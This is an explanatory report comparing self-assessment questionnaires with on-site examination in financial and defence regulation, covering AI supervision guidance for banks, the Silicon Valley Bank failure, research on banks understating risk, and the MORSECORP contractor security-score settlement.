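The council announced the withdrawal on 29 August 2024 and removed the tool from its website on 31 August 2025. The FFIEC's *CAT Sunset Statement* attributes the withdrawal to the availability of newer resources, including two from federal agencies: a new version of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) cybersecurity framework and a set of performance goals from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The council decided not to update the tool to reflect them and instead referred banks to these documents and to some that industry groups maintain. It still described the tool's controls as sound.

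State supervisors were harsher. The CSBS repeated the council's sentence about sound controls but added that the tool alone was "an inadequate assessment tool", a judgement that is not in the joint statement. It also described the alternatives as more comprehensive and more regularly updated. State regulators have a seat on the council, so this criticism did not come entirely from outside. The banks' request for a more flexible answer did, but it concerned the format and was already years old.

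The official reason is plausible, though perhaps incomplete, because a form that several agencies own jointly is slow to change, and the revised edition was eight years old by August 2025. The regulators do not seem to have thought the form harmful, since the agency that supervises credit unions kept a version derived from it (OCC, 2024).

In their withdrawal notices, the regulators did not mention any comparison between banks' scores and the breaches they later suffered. They judged the controls listed in the form to be sound, but that does not show whether banks answered truthfully, or whether banks at the intermediate level had fewer breaches than banks at baseline.

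A regulator could have settled some of this by collecting ten years of graded answers and matching them with incidents. But the user's guide tells managers to report the results to the chief executive and the board, and doesn't tell them to send the results to a regulator. Each bank also had five separate levels, so a researcher would first have had to decide which one should predict a breach.

### Guidance on models, and the AI it leaves out

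When bank supervisors turned to AI, they already had guidance on models to start from. The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued it in April 2011, and it is usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* traces the guidance to the 2008 financial crisis. Banks had relied on models that underestimated how closely losses would move together under stress, and too few people had been in a position to question the models.

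Under SR 11-7, banks were to give each model a named owner and have an independent validator test whether it worked. They were also to set thresholds for acceptable performance and keep monitoring the model once it was in use. The guidance relied on "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who understand the model, don't depend on its success, and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed.

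SR 11-7 was formally guidance, but following it seems to have become expected, much as using the cybersecurity tool did. According to the American Banker article, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule and that supervisors fully expected banks to follow it.

The agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The new guidance retains effective challenge and describes similar good practice, including testing models before use, comparing their outputs with what happened, and keeping an inventory. But the agencies state that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for departing from the guidance. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or violations of the law. They expect the guidance to matter mainly to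 banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The largest omission in SR 26-2 is in a footnote, which excludes generative and agentic AI models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Each bank's own risk management should determine how to control them. Other kinds of AI remain covered. A large bank's statistical model for scoring loan applications therefore falls under the guidance, while an AI agent that reads the same applications, requests missing documents and releases the money does not, even though it could do more damage.

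On the same day, the agencies also rescinded some of examiners' own written procedures, including the OCC's handbook booklet on model risk and its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

The American Bankers Association, the main trade group, welcomed the change, saying it made room for responsible innovation. The American Banker article agrees in part, since SR 11-7 was meant for statistical models and fitted language models badly, but it objects that the regulators removed a framework without replacing it. It predicts that examiners will still ask how a bank tests and monitors its AI agents, and that banks will have to work out for themselves what a good answer is.

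The article is also sceptical of the answers banks were likely to have ready. Most institutions have an AI committee, a list of approved tools and a policy against using any others. The policy is only an instruction, and a bank that cannot show whether staff follow it may be worse off because it believes it has dealt with the risk.

### What examiners were asking in 2026

The prediction about examiners was right. By June 2026, the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking about AI in routine examinations, according to three unnamed sources in *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a Reuters report carried by The Daily Record. One source said the subject now came up in every examination.

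Examiners first asked banks to map where they used AI in higher-risk work, such as lending, checking customers' identities and screening payments against sanctions lists. They asked whether an AI tool could reach or infer data beyond what the bank had authorised, which is a danger with systems built to connect information from many sources. They also asked whether the bank had a "kill switch" to shut a system down, and who had the authority to use it.

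Examiners also asked how banks made sure that their AI vendors, and the vendors' subcontractors, met the bank's standards for security and governance. According to one source, they asked whether the bank had an exit plan in case a vendor suffered a breach. A bank with a kill switch but no exit plan could stop a compromised system and be left with no other way to screen payments.

Some of these exchanges were in writing and others in conversation. The sources said regulators wanted to learn what banks were doing and were not yet telling them what to do. The OCC (2026) said in April that the agencies would also soon issue a public request for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI.

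State agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, took a more structured approach. In September their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners to use, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). If a bank says it uses no AI, examiners could still request lists of its software, suppliers and permitted tools, along with a log of recent changes to its platforms (PYMNTS, *Exam Prep*, 2026). Staff may have started using chatbots without permission, or a supplier's latest update may have added AI to software the bank has run for years. These documents let the examiner check an honest but mistaken "no", which was hard to do with a form that the bank scored itself.

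On 4 November, the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners. The title is the Trump administration's new name for AI in general. The framework has sixteen components, from data governance to internal audit. The OCC says it applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, so it covers much of what SR 26-2 had left out seven months earlier.

The OCC tells examiners to look at what would happen if a system failed or someone misused it, and to give less weight to how advanced it is. A simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. This is a better dividing line than the one in SR 26-2 because it is based on the possible damage. The framework also distinguishes two kinds of human oversight that banks could easily confuse. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for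 Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a human "in the loop" reviews and approves an action before it happens, while a human "on the loop" watches the system and must have the practical ability to step in.

The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves with the framework, which creates no new requirements, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). But banks usually follow such guidance closely even when it does not bind them, according to Schroeder's *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026). Within ten days, Morrison Foerster had sent clients a summary organised by the OCC's headings and recommended the framework as a view of what examiners may consider. Some banks will surely turn those headings into an internal checklist.

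Recent policies may limit what examiners can do with the answers. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked federal regulators to drop these policies, which make it harder for examiners to criticise a bank formally, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. The senator is concerned that the limits could obstruct oversight just as AI is making cyber risks worse. For example, an examiner might learn that a bank has no working kill switch but be unable to object easily.

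### The Treasury-backed framework

Banks that prefer a list can use the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which the Treasury Department released on 19 February 2026. It adapts NIST's general framework for AI risk to banks, insurers and investment firms. The industry led the work, and more than 100 financial institutions took part, according to Taft's *AI in the Crosshairs*. The framework is not mandatory (Illinois Lawyer Now, 2026).

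A firm first completes a questionnaire about how far it has adopted AI, which places it at a stage of adoption. It then turns to a matrix of 230 control objectives, each describing something the firm's controls should achieve. The matrix sorts the objectives by stage so that the firm can pick out the relevant ones. A small bank that is just starting with AI should therefore not have to work through all 230. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the last step is to implement and document the controls with the help of a guidebook and a reference guide.

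This gives the first few answers a lot of influence. A bank that understated its inherent risk in the Cybersecurity Assessment Tool still saw the same statements, but a firm that understates its adoption of AI in the Treasury-backed framework may never consider the controls for the later stages. The mistake could be innocent. For example, a community bank might use AI only to answer customers' questions and correctly place itself at an early stage. If its payments vendor later adds an agent that can reverse transactions, the bank will keep the controls it chose for a chatbot unless someone repeats the questionnaire.

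Even an up-to-date answer could mislead, because a stage describes a whole institution, while the danger may lie in a single use. A bank with one AI agent that can move money has adopted very little AI, but under the OCC's reasoning that agent deserves close attention.

A bank now gains little from choosing a flattering stage beyond less work. That would change if examiners began asking which stage it had chosen and whether it had met the matching objectives. The history of the cybersecurity tool suggests they might, especially since its withdrawal notice referred banks to the Cyber Risk Institute, the industry body whose initials are on the new framework.

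### Fixed forms and open questions

The Treasury-backed framework was slightly out of date eight weeks after it came out, when regulators rescinded SR 11-7. KPMG (2026), in a guide to the framework, lists SR 11-7 among the framework's main references. The damage is small, because the good practice in SR 11-7 is still sound. But someone has to keep revising a form like this, because others can change or withdraw the documents it builds on.

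The older tool's technology questions covered wireless networks, employees' own phones and old file-transfer connections, but not AI. A bank that gave an AI agent access to customer accounts in 2025 could have recorded it only indirectly, perhaps as one more vendor or cloud provider, and doing so might not have moved any answer to a higher level.

In return, the tool let a bank compare its 2016 and 2020 answers, and a supervisor with the completed forms of 50 similar banks could have picked out the few that lagged behind. Open questions don't allow this. Suppose examiners ask 50 banks about kill switches. At one bank, an engineer can cut off an AI agent's access in seconds, and at another, someone has to call the vendor and wait. Both banks could honestly tick "yes" on a form, whereas a good examiner will discover the difference by asking what happens next. But the agency then has 50 sets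 of notes from examiners who asked different things, and can't readily tell whether banks in general are getting better at stopping their AI systems.

How much an open question reveals also depends on the examiner's expertise. An examiner who doesn't understand AI agents may accept the words "kill switch" without asking, as a more knowledgeable one would, whether shutting an agent down leaves payments half-finished. A form at least gives the less expert examiner the questions its writers thought to ask.

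Frequent revision can keep a form current, but it removes the advantage of having a form, which is that a firm's answers can be compared from one year to the next. The OCC calls its framework a "living document" and intends to update it regularly. The insurance regulators went from version 2.0 of their AI form to version 5.0 in under a year.

The better compromise is probably to keep a few fixed questions for several years, with open questions alongside them. The fixed questions would have to concern results, because questions about particular technologies go out of date fastest. "How many minutes did it take to stop the system in your last test?" would apply to an AI agent and to whatever replaces it. The answer is a number that an examiner can compare across banks and check against the test record. A bank that has never run the test would have to leave the answer blank, which is also informative.

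Fixed questions are also easier for outsiders to criticise. Anyone could read all 494 statements in the cybersecurity tool and argue about them. But examinations are confidential, and the public learned what examiners were asking about kill switches in June because three people told a reporter.

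## Silicon Valley Bank and what on-site inspections add

Examination records normally stay confidential, but the Federal Reserve released many of them after Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023. The Californian bank served technology companies and their investors, and its parent company had about $212 billion in assets. Its examiners had far more information than a questionnaire provides. They met managers regularly and read internal reports. They also carried out more than 40 examinations and inspections in just over five years, according to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). Yet they rated the bank satisfactory or better on every component until August 2022.

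Federal Reserve staff who had not supervised Silicon Valley Bank wrote the main review of its failure. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) warns that they wrote with hindsight and in a hurry, between 13 March and 28 April. The review is still an unusually frank account of what examiners knew and when.

### The CAMELS ratings

American examiners sum up a bank's condition in a rating called CAMELS, after the initials of its six components. They grade each component from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient), with 2 meaning satisfactory and 3 less than satisfactory. They also give the bank a composite grade, which they set by judgement rather than by averaging the components. The table shows the grades the Federal Reserve published for Silicon Valley Bank.

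| Component | What examiners judge | Five reports, March 2017 to May 2021 | August 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital adequacy | Whether the owners' money could absorb losses | 2 | 2 |
| Asset quality | Whether loans and investments are likely to pay | 2 | 2 |
| Management | How well the board and managers control risk | 2 | 3 |
| Earnings | Whether profits are healthy and likely to last | 2 | 2 |
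| Liquidity | Whether the bank can pay depositors on demand | 1 | 2 |
| Sensitivity to market risk | What the bank would lose if interest rates or prices moved | 2 | 2 |
| Composite | The bank as a whole | 2 | 3 |

The bank doubled in size during the first five reports, and none of its grades changed. Liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, the two components that mattered most in the end, were both still satisfactory in its last ratings. Less than seven months later, depositors withdrew $42 billion in a day and asked for another $100 billion the next morning.

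### How the bank made its risk look smaller

The bank had taken in large deposits while interest rates were low and put much of the money into long-term bonds. When rates rose, those bonds fell in price because newer bonds paid more. The OIG reports that unrealised losses on the bonds the bank meant to hold to maturity rose from $1.3 billion at the end of 2021 to $15.2 billion a year later, when the bank's total capital was $15.5 billion. The bank could avoid taking those losses only if depositors kept their money there. But more than 94% of its deposits were uninsured, so depositors had good reason to withdraw them at the first sign of trouble.

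The bank measured this danger using the economic value of equity. This is the present value of what a bank owns minus the present value of what it owes, recalculated for a sudden change in interest rates. The result depends heavily on how long managers assume deposits will stay.

Suppose a hypothetical bank has $100 billion in bonds and $90 billion in deposits. The bonds have a duration of five years, so they lose about 5% of their value, or $5 billion, when rates rise by one percentage point. Deposits offset part of this loss, because cheap funding is worth more when rates are high. If managers assume that deposits have a duration of one year, the offset is $0.9 billion and the bank loses $4.1 billion overall. If they assume three years, the offset is $2.7 billion and the overall loss is $2.3 billion, even though the bonds and depositors are the same.

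Silicon Valley Bank did something like this in April 2022, after breaching its own limit on the measure on and off since 2017. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, it lengthened the assumed duration of its deposits on thin evidence, which reduced the reported risk. Around the same time, it was removing the hedges that would have protected it against rising rates.

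The bank treated its liquidity stress test similarly. From July 2022, it had to hold enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of stress, and at the end of August it was about $18 billion short. In October managers changed two sets of assumptions, which reduced the requirement by roughly $8 billion and $5 billion. They also borrowed more, so the response wasn't only cosmetic, and the reviewers couldn't establish why managers changed the assumptions. But the new assumptions improved the test result without adding liquid assets, and that is harder to spot than a vague questionnaire answer about human review. An examiner has to compare this quarter's assumptions with last quarter's and ask what happened in between.

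### Where the chain from risk to action broke

The board's risk committee received reports that the bank had breached its limits on interest-rate risk. But the full board's statement of risk limits omitted the measure that was breached, and the reviewers found no evidence that the full board knew of the breaches. Managers first gave the board a substantial account of the bank's liquidity in November 2022, after deposits had been falling for months.

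The warning also reached the Federal Reserve. In late 2021, its analysts noted that the bank was breaching its limits, according to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*. In June 2022, they listed it among the banks with the highest unrealised losses relative to capital, and it was larger than any bank ranked above it. In February 2023, staff used the bank as an example in a presentation about rising rates to the Federal Reserve's governors.

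The information helped the examiners assigned to the bank much less. In their August 2022 letter, they wrote that its large holdings of cash and bonds, mostly government-backed, reduced the risks of its rapid growth. The bonds were safe in that the government would repay them, but they were also the source of the losses. Earlier examiners had relied on a standard ratio that counts "core" deposits as stable funding. The bank looked solid by that ratio because it treats a start-up's $50 million deposit the same as a family's savings account.

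When Silicon Valley Bank failed, it had 31 open findings, which are examiners' formal notices of problems that a bank must fix. Similar banks had about a third as many, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*. Twelve of the findings required immediate attention, and the oldest dated from June 2019. The next table shows how long examiners took to act on the three main weaknesses.

| Weakness | Examiners had noted it by | Formal finding | Rating cut |
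|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and risk management | 2018 | Three in May 2022, on the board, risk programme and internal audit | August 2022 |
| Liquidity | March 2019 | One in March 2019, six in November 2021 | August 2022, from strong to satisfactory |
| Interest-rate risk | March 2019 | November 2022 | Planned, but the bank failed first |

After the August 2022 downgrade, supervisors began drafting a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement agreement in which the bank would have committed to fixing its governance. Nearly seven months later they were still working on it. The draft the reviewers cite is dated 10 March 2023, the day California's regulator closed the bank.

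Supervisors had several reasons for waiting. The team that took over in 2021, when the bank moved into the category for larger firms, was reluctant to overturn a satisfactory rating that colleagues had issued a few months before. Staff told the reviewers they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticising one. The hours scheduled for supervising the bank had also fallen by over 40% between 2017 and 2020. In early 2021, supervisors had considered downgrading management over its handling of technology risk, and had told the bank that enforcement action was coming. They dropped both plans after consulting California's regulator and colleagues in Washington.

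The Federal Reserve also rates its own supervisors. In 2022, board staff in Washington gave the San Francisco team's supervision of large banks the highest grade, "Strong", and praised how the team was handling Silicon Valley Bank's move into the new category. Staff who review supervisors can evidently be misled by the same tidy records as the supervisors themselves.

Supervision failed mainly at the last two steps, when examiners interpreted the information and decided what to do about it, so a better questionnaire would have helped little. One bank's failure also can't show how reliably the warning signs predict failure, since some banks with weak governance and many findings presumably survive. Still, ranking similar banks by their number of open findings would have put Silicon Valley Bank near the top.

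### What inspectors find that banks don't report

Studies covering many banks give a better idea of what an inspection adds, but they have to account for which banks get inspected, since supervisors usually choose the ones that worry them. If those banks later report more bad loans, the inspection may have uncovered those loans, or the banks may have been getting worse anyway.

Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues (2020) got around this in *The Real Effects of Bank Supervision* by using data on unexpected inspections of Italian banks, which were chosen almost at random. After an inspection, banks were more likely to reclassify loans as non-performing, meaning the borrower was no longer paying properly. Since the inspected banks were much like the others beforehand, the extra bad loans had probably been there all along. The researchers conclude that banks tend to misreport loan losses and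 keep lending to struggling firms unless somebody audits them.

*On-Site Inspecting Zombie Lending* (Bonfim and colleagues, 2023) found that inspected banks became less willing to refinance "zombie" firms. A zombie firm survives only because its bank keeps lending to it, which spares the bank from admitting a loss. The paper studied two special inspection programmes in Portugal that largely surprised the banks, one in 2012 covering construction and real estate and one in 2013 covering all sectors. It used a triple-difference design with controls for each firm in each quarter. This in effect compared an inspected bank with another bank lending to the same firm at the same time, so the firm's own troubles couldn't explain the difference.

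A more recent European study compares on-site visits with desk work, which is closer to the choice a supervisor faces when considering a questionnaire. In *Effectiveness of supervisory activities in mitigating banks' commercial real estate risk*, Jo, Demartis and Palligkinis followed large euro-area banks from 2020 to 2024. Supervisors had inspected 22 of them on site and compared the practices of another 15 in a targeted review, without visiting. The outcome measure was the coverage ratio for commercial property loans, which is the money a bank has set aside for losses divided by its non-performing loans.

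Reviewed banks and inspected banks both raised their coverage ratios compared with banks that had neither a review nor an inspection. The effect on reviewed banks was immediate but disappeared after two quarters. The effect on inspected banks was larger and lasted at least eight quarters.

Supervisors picked the banks according to risk, so the researchers treat these results as associations, not firm proof of cause. Besides the visit itself, inspections involved more follow-up than the reviews, because an inspection ends with a letter to the chief executive that lists actions and deadlines. Some of the lasting effect probably comes from that letter. A supervisor who sent a questionnaire and then enforced deadlines might get part of that effect too, though nobody in this study tried that.

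Supervisors can also catch inconsistencies without visiting a bank if they have detailed enough data. *The Disciplining Effect of Bank Supervision*, by Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik, studies Brazil's central bank, which uses software to help it supervise banks. When the software led supervisors to take action, banks revealed inconsistencies in the credit risk they had reported and tightened lending to weaker firms. This works because the central bank holds detailed records of the loans themselves, and supervisors could not search for such inconsistencies with only a bank's description of its lending policy.

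### Banks that understate their own risk

Two other studies compare banks' estimates with what later happened, without needing an inspector. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), Behn, Haselmann and Vig examined German banks after new rules let them use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed. A lower estimated chance of default meant a lower capital requirement. Banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so the researchers could compare loans under the models with loans under the older, fixed rules. They found that banks systematically underreported risk, and did so more when they had more to gain. Banks also charged higher interest on the loans whose risk the models understated, which suggests that loan officers knew these loans were riskier than the models estimated.

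Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng did something similar for trading in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (2017). Banks report a figure called value at risk, which is typically the loss they expect to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. Anyone with the daily results can count the days on which a bank lost more than its figure. When a bank's capital fell, it had noticeably more of these days in the following quarter. Banks' risk figures therefore became more optimistic when honest ones would have been most expensive for them.

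Neither study shows that anyone lied. A model has dozens of settings, and a team under pressure can make a defensible choice on each and still produce a number that is much too low. Either way, the supervisor gets a misleading number. In a questionnaire, I would be most suspicious of a self-reported figure when a good answer saves the firm money.

### Who examines, and how long ago

An examiner's judgement can also vary with who employs the examiner. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) compared the ratings that federal and state supervisors gave the same American banks, which they took turns examining on a fixed schedule. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. Both used the same rating scale, so the difference came from the examiners. States with more lenient supervisors also had more bank failures, which suggests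 that the federal examiners were not simply too strict.

Ratings also become outdated. In *Predicting Bank Failures* (1998), Cole and Gunther compared them with a statistical model based on banks' regular financial reports. If examiners had not visited a bank for more than two quarters, the model usually predicted its survival more accurately. Silicon Valley Bank received a rating in May 2021, based on work from the previous autumn, and did not receive another for 15 months. Its assets roughly doubled during 2021.

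An on-site inspection is therefore more accurate than a self-assessment, but it isn't a fixed standard for grading one. If an insurer's answers about AI disagree with an examiner's findings, the examiner is more likely to be right, though a second examiner might have disagreed with the first.

### The dispute over process and financial risk

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wants examiners to concentrate on the risks that make banks fail. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, a speech published in May 2026, she described a year-long shift towards "identifying and remediating material financial risk" (Bowman, 2026). The idea is that examiners had been spending too much effort on procedures and paperwork.

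The list of open findings at Silicon Valley Bank gives this argument some support. Thirteen of the 31 findings concerned technology, data or cybersecurity. Only one concerned interest-rate risk, and it was about the bank's modelling, not the size of its exposure. A witness told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that supervision had come to resemble management consulting and that examiners needed to focus on core financial risks. The inspector general also found that the team for large banks tended to focus on risk management and its processes, and should have looked harder at how rising rates were affecting the bank's bond holdings.

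But the same record also gives a good reason to keep examining governance. Examiners had noted weak risk management since 2018, when the bank's finances looked excellent. They left the management grade at satisfactory partly because profits were strong and nothing had gone wrong yet. Examiners who cared only about financial results would have had even less reason to worry then. By the time the bank failed, management was the only component that examiners had graded below satisfactory.

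The inspector general recommended that examiners give balanced attention to forward-looking risks and financial indicators. That seems right, and it suggests that an examiner who finds a bank's deposit model poor should also estimate how much money the bank would need if the model were wrong. The November 2021 findings on liquidity were good. They covered the stress tests, the treatment of different depositors and the plan for emergency funding, all of which mattered in March 2023. But the examiners treated them as criticisms of the bank's methods and still believed that it had enough cash.

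Regulators have since moved further in Bowman's direction. Campbell (2026) reported in *Ready or not, bank examination is changing for good* that the council of bank regulators that once issued the Cybersecurity Assessment Tool proposed reshaping CAMELS in June 2026. Banks, credit unions and supervisors all objected that the proposal left "material financial risk" undefined, Campbell (2026) reported in *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire*. Without a definition, an examiner who can't tell whether a problem is material will probably wait for more evidence, which is what went wrong in 2022.

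Bowman has commissioned another review of the failure. In September, she said its early results support new reporting practices among supervisors (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman calls for supervisory reform after preliminary SVB report*). In October, the Federal Reserve announced that it would reorganise supervision into five regions and raise the size at which banks face tougher standards (Berry, 2026, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*). The higher threshold is in tension with the 2023 review. In 2018, the Federal Reserve had raised its threshold for closer supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion in assets, which delayed closer supervision of Silicon Valley Bank by at least three years.

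### What carries over to AI

Bowman says the same approach should guide how supervisors look at banks' AI. It would work reasonably well for an AI agent that makes payments, since a bank can count money sent to the wrong place, but badly for a model that turns down creditworthy applicants. The bank loses a little business on each one and may never find out, because it can't see whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

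The main obstacle to copying the bank studies is the lack of a similar record or standard for checking an AI model's errors. Researchers could use later defaults to show that German banks had understated risk, and daily records of losses to show that trading desks had done the same. Italian inspectors could reclassify a loan because accounting rules define a bad loan. An examiner visiting the hypothetical insurer described earlier would have no record of honest customers whom the fraud model wrongly flagged. The examiner would have to create one by rechecking refused claims, which is slow but produces a number that the insurer did not choose.

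An insurer whose model fails its accuracy test can fix the model, or it can switch to easier test cases, much as Silicon Valley Bank changed its assumptions. A supervisor whose questionnaire covers only the latest score can't tell which the insurer did, so the supervisor should also ask how the test has changed since last year. Unannounced visits should also help, because a firm that knows the date of a visit can have its reviewers read files carefully just for that week.

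Rapid growth may be an even bigger problem for supervisors with AI than it was with deposits. Silicon Valley Bank took about a year to double in size, and its supervisors couldn't keep up. A company can expand an AI agent from a trial with 50 customers to all of its customers in an afternoon, and any rating supervisors gave before the expansion would be based only on the trial.

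## Defence contractors' security scores and what outside assessors found

American defence contractors score their own computer security against a published list of 110 requirements and report a single number to the Defense Department. An outside assessor can then score the same firm by the same rules, and the gap between the two scores roughly measures how far the firm overrated itself. Examiners who want to count an AI model's errors have no agreed standard of this kind.

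The list is NIST's Special Publication 800-171. Contractors have had to follow it since 2017 if they hold controlled unclassified information, meaning government material that isn't secret but is too sensitive to publish. For eight years the government mostly took their word that they were complying, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

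### How the score works

A contractor starts with 110 points and loses points for requirements it doesn't meet. According to the IT firm SSE, 44 requirements are worth five points each, 14 are worth three and 51 are worth one. The remaining requirement, a written security plan, has no point value, but a firm without a plan can't complete the assessment.

The most a firm can lose is therefore 44 × 5 + 14 × 3 + 51 × 1 = 313 points, so the lowest possible score is 110 − 313 = −203. A firm that scores zero has lost 110 of the 313 points and may have most of its defences in place, although one missing defence may be enough to let an attacker in.

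The deductions depend on the likely damage. According to the compliance vendor Ancitus, a five-point failure could let someone seriously exploit the network or steal protected data, while a one-point failure has a limited or indirect effect. This improves on the banks' retired cybersecurity tool, in which a missing board report could count against a bank as much as a missing defence. But the weights still reflect officials' judgements of severity, not estimates from breach records.

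The current regulation, eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, gives firms partial credit for unfinished work "only in limited cases". One is multi-factor login, where staff need something as well as a password, such as a code from a phone. A firm without it loses five points, and a firm that has it only for remote users and administrators loses three. A firm also loses three points instead of five if it encrypts its data with a product that lacks federal validation.

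Suppose a small machine shop makes aircraft brackets from drawings that the Air Force wants protected. Its office manager finds six one-point requirements that the shop doesn't meet and reports a score of 104. An assessor then visits and asks where the drawings go after they arrive by email. Some turn out to be on an old file server that the manager had left out of the self-assessment.

| What the assessor finds | Points the shop deducted | Points the assessor deducts |
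|---|---|---|
| Six one-point requirements unmet | 6 | 6 |
| Multi-factor login only for remote users and administrators | 0 | 3 |
| Encryption without federal validation | 0 | 3 |
| Two five-point requirements unmet on the old server | 0 | 10 |
| One three-point requirement unmet on the old server | 0 | 3 |
| **Final score** | **104** | **85** |

The server accounts for 13 points of the 19-point difference between the two scores. The manager could have understood every requirement and still missed the server, because the mistake was about which machines to count.

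### The MORSECORP case

MORSECORP, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had contracts with the Army and the Air Force. In January 2021 it reported a score of 104, the same score as the imaginary shop. A firm that truly scores 104 can be missing at most one five-point requirement.

According to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, MORSECORP admitted that it had not fully implemented the required security controls at any time from January 2018 to February 2023. The missing controls included some whose absence could lead to "significant exploitation of the network". For the first three of those years, the company had no consolidated security plan for each of its systems. Until September 2022, it also used an outside company to host its email without making sure the host met the government's security standards.

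In July 2022 a cybersecurity consultant told MORSECORP that its score was −142. According to the settlement agreement, the consultant found only about 22% of the 110 controls in place, or roughly 24. The company had deducted six points when it should have deducted 252.

MORSECORP left its score of 104 in the government's database. In January 2023 its head of security filed a complaint against the company and its chief executive under the False Claims Act, according to the law firm Foley's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration*. The Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over false claims for public money and keep a share of any recovery. The government served a subpoena that March. In June, 11 months after the consultant's warning, the company corrected its score. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million,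 of which the whistleblower received $851,000.

According to *For Better or MORSE* (Byers, Chao and colleagues, 2025), this was the first False Claims Act settlement based on a defence contractor's failure to update its own score after an outside assessor gave it a lower one. The settlement includes no allegation that anyone broke into the company's systems. None was needed, because a false certification creates liability whether or not a breach follows, as the security firm Hive Systems points out in *Update on the CMMC Pause*. The case is therefore good evidence that a self-score can be badly wrong, but no evidence that low scores predict attacks.

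MORSECORP left its reported security score unchanged for most of a year after an independent consultant assessed the company. The consultant reported to MORSECORP, which didn't pass the result on. A supervisor who asks firms whether they have had an outside review should probably also ask for the review itself and its date.

### Evidence from more than one firm

The MORSECORP case came to light because an insider sued, so it can't show how many other contractors' scores are wrong. Evidence on other firms is limited.

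In 2022 the Defense Department's inspector general reviewed ten research contractors and found all ten in violation of the NIST standards, CSIS reports. If the ten had been a random sample, one could be 95% confident that at least 74% of research contractors were in violation, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. But auditors often don't choose firms at random. A firm that misses a single one-point requirement is also in violation, even though its true score is 109 out of 110. The audit suggests that full compliance was rare, but it doesn't show how much firms overstated their scores.

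In a survey covered by the trade publication MeriTalk, 63% of contractors that had been assessed by outsiders said they passed on the first attempt. Of the assessed firms, 97% had used a managed services provider or an advisory firm to prepare. They had also gone ahead before the general requirement took effect, and presumably most of them expected to pass, so firms that are still waiting may do worse. But a firm can fail narrowly, and the survey relied on firms' own accounts of their results.

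The security company RADICL reports that its new clients average "well below 50" when it first assesses them, and that the scores contractors submit are often much higher than a genuine assessment would support. It gives no sample size. Its clients came to it for help, and it earns money by fixing the problems it finds, so its report is weak evidence about contractors in general.

Two industry surveys from August 2026 also cast doubt on contractors' scores. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) covers reports from Kiteworks and CyberSheath, which both sell security products or services to contractors. Some contractors concede that their rising scores may be inaccurate, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*. Contractors have little reason to invent such an admission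 in an anonymous survey.

The Defense Department could do much better with records it already has. Its assessment centre, DIBCAC (2020), distinguishes three levels of confidence in a score. "Basic" is the contractor's self-assessment, "medium" adds a review of documents and a discussion, and "high" adds checks in which assessors look over the contractor's shoulder. A contract clause in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) requires contractors to give government assessors access to their facilities, systems and staff when the department wants a medium or high assessment. Summary scores from all three levels go into the same database.

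An official could therefore calculate the gap between the basic and high scores of any contractor that has both. No such comparison seems to be public. A published comparison would still overstate the average gap if the centre, like most bank supervisors, visits the firms that worry it most. A random sample of even 100 contractors would do more to settle the question than all the surveys.

### Independent checks of British government systems

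British government departments largely assessed their own cybersecurity until April 2023, when the Cabinet Office introduced a scheme called GovAssure. A department still completes a self-assessment, but an independent assessor then reviews it. The National Audit Office, which audits the government for Parliament, described the first results in its January 2025 report *Government cyber resilience*.

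Assessors examined 58 critical IT systems in 2023–24 and found significant gaps. Several fundamental controls were poorly developed across departments, including monitoring systems for attacks and planning how to respond to them. The auditors also counted at least 228 outdated "legacy" systems and found that the government did not know how vulnerable these were.

Departments have strong reasons to protect their critical systems first, so their other systems may well be less secure. But GovAssure also introduced a more detailed framework, and some of the poor results probably come from its harder questions. Separating the effect of those questions from the effect of outside assessment would require comparing each department's self-assessment under the new framework with the assessor's verdict.

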